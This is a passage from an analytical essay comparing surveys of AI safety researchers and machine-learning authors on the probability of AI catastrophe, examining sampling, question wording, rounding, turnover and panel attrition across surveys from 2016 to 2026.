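The organisers' invitation lists differed in much more than MIRI. Only the 2021 organiser invited OpenAI's staff, who were the least worried group and lowered that survey's average, with a mean of 21% on the misalignment question. Among the 16 respondents from FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, which both surveys covered, the mean is higher, at 30%, and the median is 25%.

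The different lists can therefore explain the remaining difference only if people at the institutions invited only in 2020 were less worried. If half of the 2020 answers came from institutions that both surveys covered, and these people averaged 30% in both years, the other half would need to have averaged 16%. That is quite possible for a group that included policy think tanks and small institutes with broad interests. The 2021 organiser thought the earlier survey had reached fewer AI researchers and more groups for which advanced AI wasn't the top priority.

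Differences between technical and governance researchers support this explanation. In 2021, the 26 respondents who described themselves only as technical safety researchers had a median of 35% on the misalignment question, while the ten who described themselves only as governance or strategy researchers had a median of 16.5%. Leaving out the named MIRI staff lowers the technical median only to 30%. A sample with more governance researchers would have had a lower average even if neither group's views had changed between the two years. The 2020 organisers surveyed both kinds of researcher but did not publish separate figures for the overall risk.

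### The list of answers and the meaning of "drastically"

In 2020 respondents chose from a list of 33 probabilities, starting at 0.0001%. Fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%, one of them 100%. In 2021 respondents could type any number. The 2021 organiser argued that a list like the 2020 one makes low answers look normal. Someone picking from it at random would choose 10% or less about 45% of the time. On his screen, respondents would have had to scroll through three pages to reach 65%, though he doubted that the order of the options made a big difference.

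Only four of the 43 usable answers to the misalignment question were below 10%, which fits the idea that the 2020 list led people to give lower estimates. But nobody offered the two formats to comparable people at the same time, so the effect could be ten points or zero. AI Impacts handled this better in its surveys of machine-learning authors by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of its extinction questions. Splitting the respondents in either the 2020 or 2021 survey would have left fewer than 40 answers per version, so a modest effect would still have been hard to detect.

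The wording affected answers in the opposite direction from what the definitions suggest. "Existential catastrophe" sounds worse than a future whose value is "drastically less than it could have been", even if a philosopher would treat the two as the same. One of the 2020 organisers thought some respondents might have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, despite the clarifications. That mistake would have lowered the 2020 answers.

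Readers of the 2021 results also disagreed about how large a loss counts as drastic. The organiser would have counted the loss of a tenth of the future's potential value. Others pointed out that the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, reserves the term for cases where very little of the potential remains. The organiser replied that the threshold would matter little because most AI disasters he had in mind would destroy almost everything, but said he might specify a number if he ran the survey again.

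Three respondents' comments show how much the interpretation could change one person's answer. A MIRI researcher who gave 96% on the misalignment question would have given about 85% if deployers who didn't care what happened did not count as having had an intention. An FHI respondent answered 56% and said a literal reading would make it 38%. Another gave 50% but thought the most plausible narrow reading made the answer about 15%. If all three had given their lower figure, the overall mean would have fallen by only 1.5 points. The other respondents may have had similar doubts without writing them down.

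### Anchoring and the surveyor's views

The 2021 survey grew out of an argument on the EA Forum, where the organiser had criticised an analysis that gave some AI risks a low probability. He warned that respondents who had followed the discussion might have been influenced by the numbers they had just read. Respondents also knew the survey was his, and he worked at MIRI and was known to think the risk was high, so some may have moved their answers towards his.

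Social pressure can also lower answers. One respondent to the 2020 survey later recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% where they expected respected colleagues to say 10%, though they gave their real estimate anyway. A reader who had collected about 15 earlier estimates of AI risk found that the 2021 results would rank roughly fourth highest. The 2021 organiser explained that optimists are more willing to publish a figure, since a small but worrying probability sounds scientific and a large one sounds like a prophecy of doom. This is a good reason to distrust averages of published P(doom) figures, but it doesn't explain why the 2021 survey's estimates were higher than the 2020 survey's, because neither organiser published names with answers.

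Length may also have affected who responded. The 2021 survey had two questions and took a few minutes, while the 2020 survey was much longer, so the 2021 survey could have reached busier or less interested people. It is unclear whether such people are more or less worried about AI catastrophe.

Some researchers may have grown more worried in those nine months. One OpenAI respondent in 2021 wrote that their estimates had barely moved in about two years, but that is one person out of 44. Of the remaining explanations, the different mix of institutions and roles seems the strongest, since answers in 2021 differed widely between groups and the invitation lists certainly differed. The list of answers probably contributed as well. The evidence for anchoring is weaker, since it consists only of the organiser acknowledging a risk that he couldn't measure.

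### The 2026 summit

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that runs events for the effective altruism movement, surveyed people attending its Summit on Existential Security in February 2026. It published the answers of the 59 who agreed. Their estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half were between 14% and 50%. The most common band was 20–29%, but nine people (15%) answered 70% or more.

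Nobody answered below 5%, whereas the lowest answer in August 2020 was 0.1%. People who expected powerful AI sooner tended to give higher risks, though the correlation between expected year and risk was weak (−0.25). An invitation list that favours people with short timelines would therefore slightly favour worried people.

"Human disempowerment" was as hard to interpret as "drastically" had been in 2021. One respondent wrote that they would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was significantly more likely, and added that it might not be bad. A third asked how much control most people have over their own time even now. Respondents who define the term differently could give different probabilities even if they expect the same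 future.

The question also covered every cause. One respondent thought extinction would be hard to bring about and said most of their probability came from the effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. However, the 2100 deadline excludes later disasters that the 2020 and 2021 questions included.

The 2026 mean of 34% is 6 points below the 2021 mean on the misalignment question. With 43 and 59 widely scattered answers, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so the drop could easily be chance. The 2026 mean is also almost the same as the 35% mean in 2021 among respondents not known to work at MIRI. It is unknown how many MIRI staff answered in 2026.

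### Who was at the summit

The critic's guess that the invited cluster represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject comes from a comment under the published results. In it, he complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they already agreed with a particular set of ideas. He said the guests then read memos by some of the most central proponents of those ideas and answered a poll, and the organisers presented the results as what leaders in the field think.

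One organiser conceded that the guests were selected for such views, and thought this fair for an event about existential risk. The organiser denied that the memos had shaped the answers much. Attendees' votes had determined which memos were most prominent soon after the platform opened, and many people had probably filled in the survey before reading them. The disputed memos argued for more work on humans using AI to seize power, so they could have influenced answers about where to spend money, but they seem less likely to have changed anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction.

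Another commenter thought the critic's point concerned other groups who care about existential risk, and listed five:

- MIRI and people with similar views
- campaigners for a pause in AI development
- academic machine-learning researchers
- people who study risks from many AI systems interacting with each other and with society
- Anthropic, whose staff are more favourable to competing at the frontier

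An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter was more worried about seniority. He thought "AI safety leaders" was the wrong label because averaging over a gathering of that size mixes a few people who lead the field's thinking with many who don't. He suggested asking instead whether the sharpest critics of the consensus were invited, and guessed that the summit would do moderately well on that test.

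None of this shows whether 34% is too high or too low for the field. Including more MIRI staff and pause campaigners would presumably raise it, and including more academics would lower it. If the critic's 30% referred to people in the field, and the 59 were typical of that group, the field's mean could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

### Surveys between 2021 and 2026

No one seems to have asked the same institutions the 2020 or 2021 questions again. Surveys of safety researchers since then have sampled different groups, and most didn't ask for a probability.

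Conjecture (2023), an AI safety company, polled its own staff in April 2023 and received 23 replies. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 70% from an inability to control advanced AI, and 80% when misuse was included. The means were 59% and 71%. A reader of *Conjecture internal survey* on LessWrong advised against changing one's estimates based on the result, because the company's founder, Connor Leahy, put the chance of doom at around 90% and organisations tend to attract people who agree with their leaders. The reader added that the same numbers from AI staff at Facebook would be much stronger evidence.

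A single organisation can substantially change a small survey's mean. If Conjecture's 23 staff, whose mean estimate was 71%, had joined the 59 people in the 2026 sample, the overall mean would have been about 44% instead of 34%.

The largest survey of the community in these years came from AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They recruited nearly all of the roughly 125 alignment researchers who answered through a post on LessWrong, promising a $40 charity donation for each eligible respondent. Anyone who read the site could take part, so there was no fixed list of invitees and no response rate.

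A critic on LessWrong expected that busy, well-established researchers wouldn't spend 15 minutes on a form from a little-known company, so the sample would lean towards less involved people. The company replied that the range of organisations and the number of funded researchers in the sample were better evidence of its quality. About 18% of respondents said they helped lead an alignment organisation. The employers that respondents chose to name included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and METR, but not Google DeepMind, MIRI or CHAI.

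About 40% of the sample had been involved in alignment for two years or more. The other 60% had arrived since the spring of 2022, so almost none of them could have been in the field during the 2020 and 2021 surveys. An open invitation on a discussion site may attract more newcomers than a staff list would, but 60% is also close to the minimum share of newcomers in McAleese's counts.

Berg and his co-writers asked people to rate their agreement with statements on a five-point scale, so the results can't be converted into a P(doom). More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, but someone might support that whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or 95%. Most did not think alignment research was on track to solve the problem before human-level AI arrived, and most did not expect human-level AI within five years.

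Berg and colleagues also asked people to predict the community's answers. Respondents wrongly thought that most of their colleagues expected human-level AI within five years, and they underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about alignment. If social pressure led people to adjust their public estimates towards what they believed the community thought, these errors would make the estimates gloomier than the community's actual view. That would raise the survey averages, whereas the uneasy respondent of 2020 felt pressure in the opposite direction.

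*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) gathered opinions through interviews. The interviewer chose people in AI safety partly for their diversity of opinion and background and partly because they were easy to track down. This is a sensible way to collect arguments but a poor basis for an average, because it deliberately overrepresents unusual views. The interviewer also noticed that people interpreted the questions somewhat differently, so they were often answering slightly different ones. Respondents to the 2021 and 2026 surveys described the same problem in their comments.

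## Repeated surveys of machine-learning authors

Katja Grace led AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It is the longest series that repeats the same questions with the same kind of sample. None of the surveys of safety researchers did this. AI Impacts reports that it kept the questions almost identical each time, with small edits to some task descriptions and a few additions.

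However, the series shows trends among the people from whom the safety community recruits, not in the community itself. AI Impacts invites people who published in leading machine-learning venues during the previous year, and few of them work on safety. In the 2023 round, 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the share of safety researchers in its sample.

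### Who the four rounds reached

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | Above 15% | 17% | 15% | 10% |

Until 2023, AI Impacts invited authors from only two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. That year it added three more conferences and a journal, and the number of invitations rose from a little over 4,000 to about 20,000. The expansion probably didn't change the averages much. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two.

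AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, which reported the main figures, AI Impacts removed 472 of the 2,052 respondents (23%) because it had invited them by mistake. If earlier rounds kept such people, the screening could account for a small part of any difference between the 2023 and 2024 results.

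### Estimates of extinction or disempowerment

In its general question about risk, AI Impacts asks for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Kestin and Soares give the 2023 mean as 16.2%, from 1,321 answers, and Portfolio gives the 2024 mean as 18.3%.

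AI Impacts randomly assigns other respondents to one of two variants of the question. In 2024 the three versions together received 1,489 answers, with a mean of 18.2%. Of this combined group, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. In 2023 the share who gave at least 10% was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, so the 2024 figure is at the top of that range.

AI Impacts has also asked about "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, since 2016. The median estimate of their probability was 5% in both 2016 and 2023.

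The medians were stable for seven years and then doubled in 14 months, but the mean on the general question rose by only 2.1 points, or about an eighth, over the same 14 months. Answers to another question also suggest a modest change. AI Impacts asked what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, although 34% still wanted development to go faster than the current pace.

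### Why the median doubled

Scientific American noted that headlines about the 2023 results were all variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The median doubled in 2024, but a headline saying that the risk had doubled would be misleading because people answer in round numbers. Many say 5% or 10% and very few say 7%, so the median tends to stay on one round number until it jumps to the next.

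Suppose that 100 researchers answer in each of two rounds, and their answers differ by only two people.

| Answer | Earlier round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 27 |
| 5% | 23 | 22 |
| 10% | 17 | 19 |
| 25% | 14 | 14 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 |
| 90% | 6 | 6 |
| **Median** | 5% | 10% |
| **Mean** | 18.0% | 18.2% |

One person has moved from 1% to 10% and another from 5% to 10%. The median has doubled, and the mean has risen by less than 0.2 percentage points.

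The median can also stay the same while many people change their minds. If 17 of the 19 people who answered 10% in the later round switched to 25%, the median would still be 10%, but the mean would rise by about 2.5 points, more than it actually rose between 2023 and 2024. The constant median of 5% from 2016 to 2023 is therefore weak evidence that nobody grew more worried in those years.

Some critics suspect that respondents who aren't used to probabilities say 5% when they mean something far smaller. If so, this would put even more answers on 5% and make the median less sensitive to real changes of opinion.

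The mean is a better guide here, but its rise could also be partly chance. If the real answers were as spread out as the invented ones, their standard deviation would be about 24 points. If about half of the 2024 respondents received the general question, as in 2023, the standard error of the change in the mean would be about 1.1 points. The true change could then plausibly be anywhere from zero to a little over four points.

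### Framing effects

In 2023 the median answer was 10% for the version of the extinction question about humans' inability to control advanced AI, and 5% for the other versions. Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause such a disaster, so this can't be more likely than a disaster caused by AI in general. Naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Rounding probably exaggerates the gap, since a few answers could move the median from 5% to 10%.

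The effects on forecasts of AI progress are much larger. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asks others the same question about every occupation. Respondents give very different dates for the two, though they sound like nearly the same event. The table shows the year by which respondents thought each had a 50% chance of happening.

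| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

The two dates were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that people asked about occupations had to consider several particular jobs first, including truck driver and surgeon, and that only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

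The answer format also affects the estimates. Some respondents gave the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and others gave its probability by certain years. In 2023, the estimated time until a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 17 years with the first format and 34 years with the second.

The trends also depend on how the question is worded. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for every task moved one year earlier, while the predicted date for every occupation moved 28 years later. For 15 of the 18 specific milestones that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had. If researchers had simply become more optimistic or pessimistic about the speed of progress, all these dates should have moved in the same direction.

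### Whether unconcerned researchers answer

When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results on the EA Forum, in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader argued that many AI researchers don't worry much about the risks and may never have opened the survey. The reader had run surveys and talked to two computer-science professors, one of whom thought the results didn't match the level of concern among colleagues. Someone else asked why impressions from such conversations should be less biased than the survey.

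*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of a different bias, suggesting that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both biases could affect the same sample, since some people expect AI to become very powerful and fear it for that reason.

AI Impacts has answered the critics at length. It describes the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", pays respondents, and sends them many reminders. About 15% of the people who looked at the 2023 questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction.

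About 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey. AI Impacts considered the case where those who left were the least worried 5%, and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the second of the two questions that mention extinction. The true medians would then be at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, which are both still 5%.

AI Impacts also found that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as all respondents. This is the best evidence that safety enthusiasts didn't produce the 2023 result, because people who have hardly considered the subject are unlikely to have answered to promote a view about it. It is less convincing as a reply to the reader on the EA Forum, who was worried about people who didn't answer. Researchers who ignore any survey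 about the future of AI might give lower estimates than people who have thought equally little about the subject but are willing to take a 15-minute one.

Some differences in response rates probably lowered the estimates. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to answer as invitees in general, and those who answered gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment. Women were 66% as likely to answer and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of invitees.

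AI Impacts defends its 15% response rate as normal or high for a survey of this size, citing an analysis in which surveys with more than 20,000 invitations had an expected rate of about 10%. This is a fair defence of the organisers' competence, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample. Without assumptions about the people who didn't answer in 2024, the share of all invitees who would give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

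AI Impacts also compares its methods with those of the University College London survey in which only 3% of researchers named existential risks as their main worry. That survey had a response rate of 4%, and its organisers seem to have excluded about 20% of the completed answers. The comparison looks less favourable to AI Impacts for its 2024 round, in which it excluded 23%, although it had a good reason to remove people who were never meant to be invited.

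These checks support the claim that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more, but not the claim that the median has reached 10%. Only 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or higher, so overrepresenting safety researchers by a few percentage points could explain the 10% median, though not the earlier one.

### A falling response rate

The response rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, so any non-response bias may have changed and affected the trend.

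Suppose 45% of the 2023 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, around the middle of the reported range. Of every 100 people invited in 2023, 15 answered, about seven with estimates of at least 10% and eight with lower ones. Of every 100 invited in 2024, ten answered, about five in each group. If nobody changed their mind, the number of answers would have to fall by about a quarter in the more worried group and by about 40% in the less worried group. That is a large difference between the groups, but a smaller one would still explain part of the change.

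Safety researchers could have contributed to the rise. Their papers made up 1.0% of those accepted by the three main conferences in 2022 and 1.5% in 2023, the publication years for the last two rounds. If they made up the same proportions of authors and 40% of them answered each time, roughly the rate in the May 2021 survey of the safety community, they would have supplied 2.7% of the answers in the 2023 round and 6% in the 2024 round. If their estimates averaged 20 points higher than other authors', the increase in their share would have raised the overall mean by about 0.7 points, a third of the actual rise.

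### Turnover among conference authors

The population that AI Impacts invites also changes quickly. *AI's top research conference morphed into a recruiting extravaganza* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that NeurIPS received 9,634 submissions in 2022 and 13,330 in 2023. NeurIPS (2024) reports 17,491 in 2024. If the number of authors at all six venues grew as fast as NeurIPS submissions did between 2022 and 2023, at least 28% of authors eligible for the 2024 round were not eligible for the previous one.

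The share of entrants would be that low only if everyone who published in 2022 did so again in 2023. Many presumably didn't, since more than half of the people who posted a computer-science paper to arXiv in 2021 posted nothing in 2025. The true share could easily be 50% or more.

Entrants would need to be only modestly more worried than stayers to produce the rise in the mean. If entrants made up 28% of the population and nobody else's views changed, they would have to average about 7.6 points above the stayers to raise the mean by 2.1 points. If they made up 60%, a gap of 3.5 points would be enough. A gap in that direction is plausible, because less experienced machine-learning researchers were somewhat more worried than their seniors in the 2022 round.

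Because people who studied in Asia give higher estimates, an increase in their share of the authors would also raise the average, even if no one changed their mind. AI Impacts records where respondents took their first degree, so it could check for this effect by reweighting the answers.

The list of invitees doesn't seem to have grown with the conferences, since AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people in each of the last two rounds. Paper Digest's *NeurIPS 2024 Papers & Highlights* (2024) counts about 17,000 authors at NeurIPS alone that year, so a list of 20,000 for six venues must leave out many people, even though some publish at several venues. AI Impacts can only write to authors whose addresses it can find, and it has slightly changed how it finds them over the years. If authors who are easy to contact differ in their views from the rest, these changes would also affect the average.

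In the turnover identity, staff of frontier AI companies who no longer publish in these venues count as leavers, even though they still work on AI. Their absence probably has little effect on the trend. If they had made up 5% of eligible authors and their estimates had differed from everyone else's by 20 points, losing all of them between two rounds would change the mean by only one point.

The direction of this effect is unclear. In Severin Field's survey, researchers in industry agreed slightly more than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks. But frontier companies employ some of the most worried researchers, including Evan Hubinger. The loss matters more to anyone who wants to know what the people building the newest models think, because the series becomes a worse source for this every year.

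The dates are better evidence that individuals changed their minds. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for machines that could do every task moved by only one year, although newcomers must have replaced or outnumbered much of the 2016 population by then. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a much shorter time for the population to change, the date moved 13 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. The new venues can't explain the shift, since their authors gave similar answers to those from the original two. Most likely, many researchers who were already publishing came to expect powerful AI sooner.

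If so, their estimates of the danger didn't obviously rise too, since the median for extremely bad outcomes was still 5% in 2023. Rounding could hide a modest rise. Researchers who moved their dates forward may also have seen no reason to expect a worse outcome. To find out, AI Impacts would have to compare the same people's answers in both rounds, but apart from a 2019 follow-up of some earlier respondents, each survey in the series used a new sample.

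## What happens to the credences of the same people

Few researchers have asked the same people the same question about AI twice, and nobody seems to have tracked a group of safety researchers' estimates of catastrophe over several years. The closest studies either asked about something else, such as when powerful AI will arrive, or repeated the question after only weeks or even an hour.

| People asked twice | Number | Interval | Question | Change |
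|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts and superforecasters | 264 | Nine months | Size of AI's impact on society by 2040, on a ten-level scale | Experts up 0.20 levels, superforecasters up 0.39 |
| Machine-learning authors | 49 | Three to three and a half years | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2062 to 2076 |
| Forecasters concerned and sceptical about AI | 22 | About two months | Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Little |
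| Audience at a public talk | 89 | About an hour | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment | Mean up from 50.5% to 56.9% |

The changes in the last column are estimates of the stayers' term in the turnover identity, though the groups they cover only partly overlap with the safety community.

### The expert panel

The largest panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to continue through 2028. Every month it surveys 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the American public answer the same questions.

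Most waves cover a new topic, so for its first nine months the panel could not show whether anyone had changed their mind. Wave 8, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat a question from Wave 1. The question was how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

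According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level.

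The rise is small but probably not due to chance. If about a quarter of people moved by more than one level, the standard deviation of the individual changes was probably around 0.9, so the experts' rise is about three standard errors. It could still be a passing reaction to that spring's news, which would affect everyone at once. A third measurement would help show whether the change lasted, which is why the American opinion researchers discussed above needed three interviews with each person.

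Between Wave 1 and Wave 8, the share of matched experts who gave their highest probability to level 8 rose from 38% to 53%, while their mean rose by a fifth of a level. Reporting only the share would make their change of mind look much larger.

None of this measures worry, because someone can expect AI to matter as much as agriculture did and expect it to be wonderful. Most of LEAP's members are also not safety researchers, although its policy group includes staff from Epoch AI and the governance institute GovAI.

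### LEAP on catastrophe

In Wave 9, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios, a slow one in which AI remains a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. Experts also gave estimates without assuming either scenario.

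| Assumed progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

No earlier wave seems to have asked this question, so these figures are a baseline and cannot yet show a trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the next wave, which asked about AI's possible benefits instead. If LEAP repeats the catastrophe question, the comparison will be unusually informative, because the first answers came just before the summer's incidents.

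The table also shows how an expert's estimate could rise even if they still think each kind of AI is as dangerous as before. For example, if someone gives a 2% chance of catastrophe under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, moving 20 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one raises their overall estimate for 2100 by 0.2 × (10 − 2), or 1.6 points. The same experts expected a larger impact from AI in spring 2026 than in summer 2025, so they would probably have given a lower chance of catastrophe in 2025. This is a guess based on their other answers, and the difference is unlikely to have been large.

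### Machine-learning authors in 2016 and 2019

In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) wrote to all 352 people who had answered the first AI Impacts survey in 2016. Eighty-four replied, and after exclusions the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers on when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year by which the group gave this a 50% chance, in aggregate, moved from 2062 to 2076, but with only 49 people the change was not statistically significant.

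Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a fresh sample of authors from the 2018 conferences, whose date was 2060, against 2058 for the whole 2016 sample. At face value, individuals had become more sceptical about fast progress while newcomers kept the field's average almost unchanged, a shift that two cross-sections would hide. But the newcomers may have been no more optimistic than the returning respondents, because they answered an easier question, about machines that beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. People should expect that sooner than machines that do everything better and more cheaply.

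In the 2019 survey, the median respondent gave a 2% chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", compared with 5% in the AI Impacts rounds of 2016 and 2023. Zhang and colleagues pooled the panel with the new sample for this question, after finding no significant difference between the two groups' overall outlook. At most 84 of the 373 people who answered it had taken part in 2016. The lower median might come from new respondents, the different definition of the machines or people's habit of answering in round numbers. The published figures can't show whether any of the original respondents had become less worried.

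This is still the only test of how individual machine-learning authors' forecast dates change over several years, and it ended before forecasts moved sharply earlier between 2022 and 2023.

### Drop-out

Only 49 of the 2016 respondents (14%) appear in the matched comparison. Of those who replied again in 2019, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. In both surveys, people who studied in Asia expected powerful machines much sooner. Their underrepresentation may help to explain why the 49 gave a later date in 2016 than the full sample, 2062 instead of 2058.

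LEAP has kept more of its members. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 of 339 experts (82%) and 58 of 60 superforecasters. Among the experts, economists had the highest response rate (60 of 68) and people from industry the lowest (57 of 76). About two-thirds of the combined panel, 264 people, answered both Wave 1 and Wave 8. Even if they included all 60 superforecasters, the other 204 were 60% of the experts.

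People drop out of demanding studies faster. NIMLAS (2026), a research network at the University of Michigan, lists frequent waves, the burden on participants, sensitive topics and earlier non-response among the factors associated with drop-out. LEAP runs monthly, and its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

Drop-out can distort a trend by moving the group average when particular people leave. For example, *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) interviewed people about AI in museums every year from 2023, starting with 23 participants and ending with 19. Both collection researchers withdrew before the 2025 interviews, and one of them had been among the strongest opponents of AI in 2023. Later interviews showed less resistance, perhaps partly because that person was no longer taking part.

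Matching removes this problem because it excludes the people who dropped out from both dates, but it doesn't show how their views changed. Suppose that 204 LEAP experts answered in both waves and raised their forecasts by 0.20 levels on average. If the 135 others had lowered theirs by an average of only 0.3 levels, the mean change among all 339 would be about zero. Larger studies face the same difficulty. *Raking for estimation and inference in panel models with nonignorable attrition* (2025) examines an American panel that lost 904 of its 4,207 members (21.5%) between its first two waves. Those who left were less likely to be white and more likely to be depressed, and the paper warns that analysing only the people who stayed may give wrong answers.

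Another weakness of expert panels is that people may come and go for reasons connected with the subject. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) studies a central-bank survey of inflation forecasts that more than 130 forecasters have joined at some point. Only 16 had a long enough record for the paper's core panel, and participation was often least stable when the economy was hardest to predict. The same could happen with an AI panel. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, safety staff at AI companies might be too busy to answer, or their employers might prefer that they didn't, just when their answers would be most useful.

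### The effect of being asked repeatedly

People who answer a survey every month may stop being typical of the group they represent. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* acknowledges that yearly interviews may have led participants to pay more attention to AI and to offer the interviewer a coherent story of personal growth.

LEAP's experts write explanations for their forecasts that average 92 words, so they have probably thought about AI's impact in 2040 more carefully than most of their colleagues. If careful thought raises people's expectations, the panel's expectations could rise faster than those of the professions its members come from. They could also rise more slowly, because members who remember an earlier answer may repeat it to seem consistent.

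The institute also publishes the results of each wave, so members can see what the others think. The gap between experts and superforecasters on the impact question halved between Wave 1 and Wave 8, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. Superforecasters may have moved because AI progressed, or because they had read that the experts expected a larger impact. Adjusting to the experts' views can be reasonable, but it would not be independent evidence about AI.

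### Months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether argument changes people's estimates. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the 2022 tournament, which ran from June to October and brought superforecasters together with experts on nuclear war, disease, AI and other threats. The 169 participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. According to a summary by the Longterm Wiki, few of them changed their views.

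Perhaps the superforecasters and experts had little reason to defer to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. Those results would not have supported a superforecaster who had moved towards the experts in 2022 on the theory that specialists know best, or an expert who had moved the other way.

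After the tournament, the institute ran a smaller, more intensive version in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 about 20 percentage points higher than the sceptical group did, and neither side moved far towards the other. This lack of movement is better evidence of settled views than it may appear, because the institute had chosen people for their disagreement. Some of them had presumably first given a number that was unusually high or low for them, so their second answers should have drifted towards the middle even if nobody had learned anything.

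Participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that they expected one of the best, which concerned one of their main disagreements, to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or roughly one point out of 20. If safety researchers are like the concerned group, incidents and new results may change the average among existing members slowly, and a jump of 10 or 15 points in a few years would need some other explanation.

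The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. Part of their apparent disagreement about danger was therefore about speed, or about which outcomes count as an existential catastrophe.

Delphi studies, by contrast, encourage experts to revise their ratings. Experts rate risks anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and then rate the risks again. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a three-round Delphi study that ran in late 2025. Any change between rounds comes from individuals updating their views, but over a few weeks it mostly reflects what they learned about each other's reasoning rather than developments in AI.

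### A comparison that the tournament invites

The tournament asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period by 2100, and LEAP's Wave 9 asked about almost the same event. The medians appear to form a trend, but this may be misleading.

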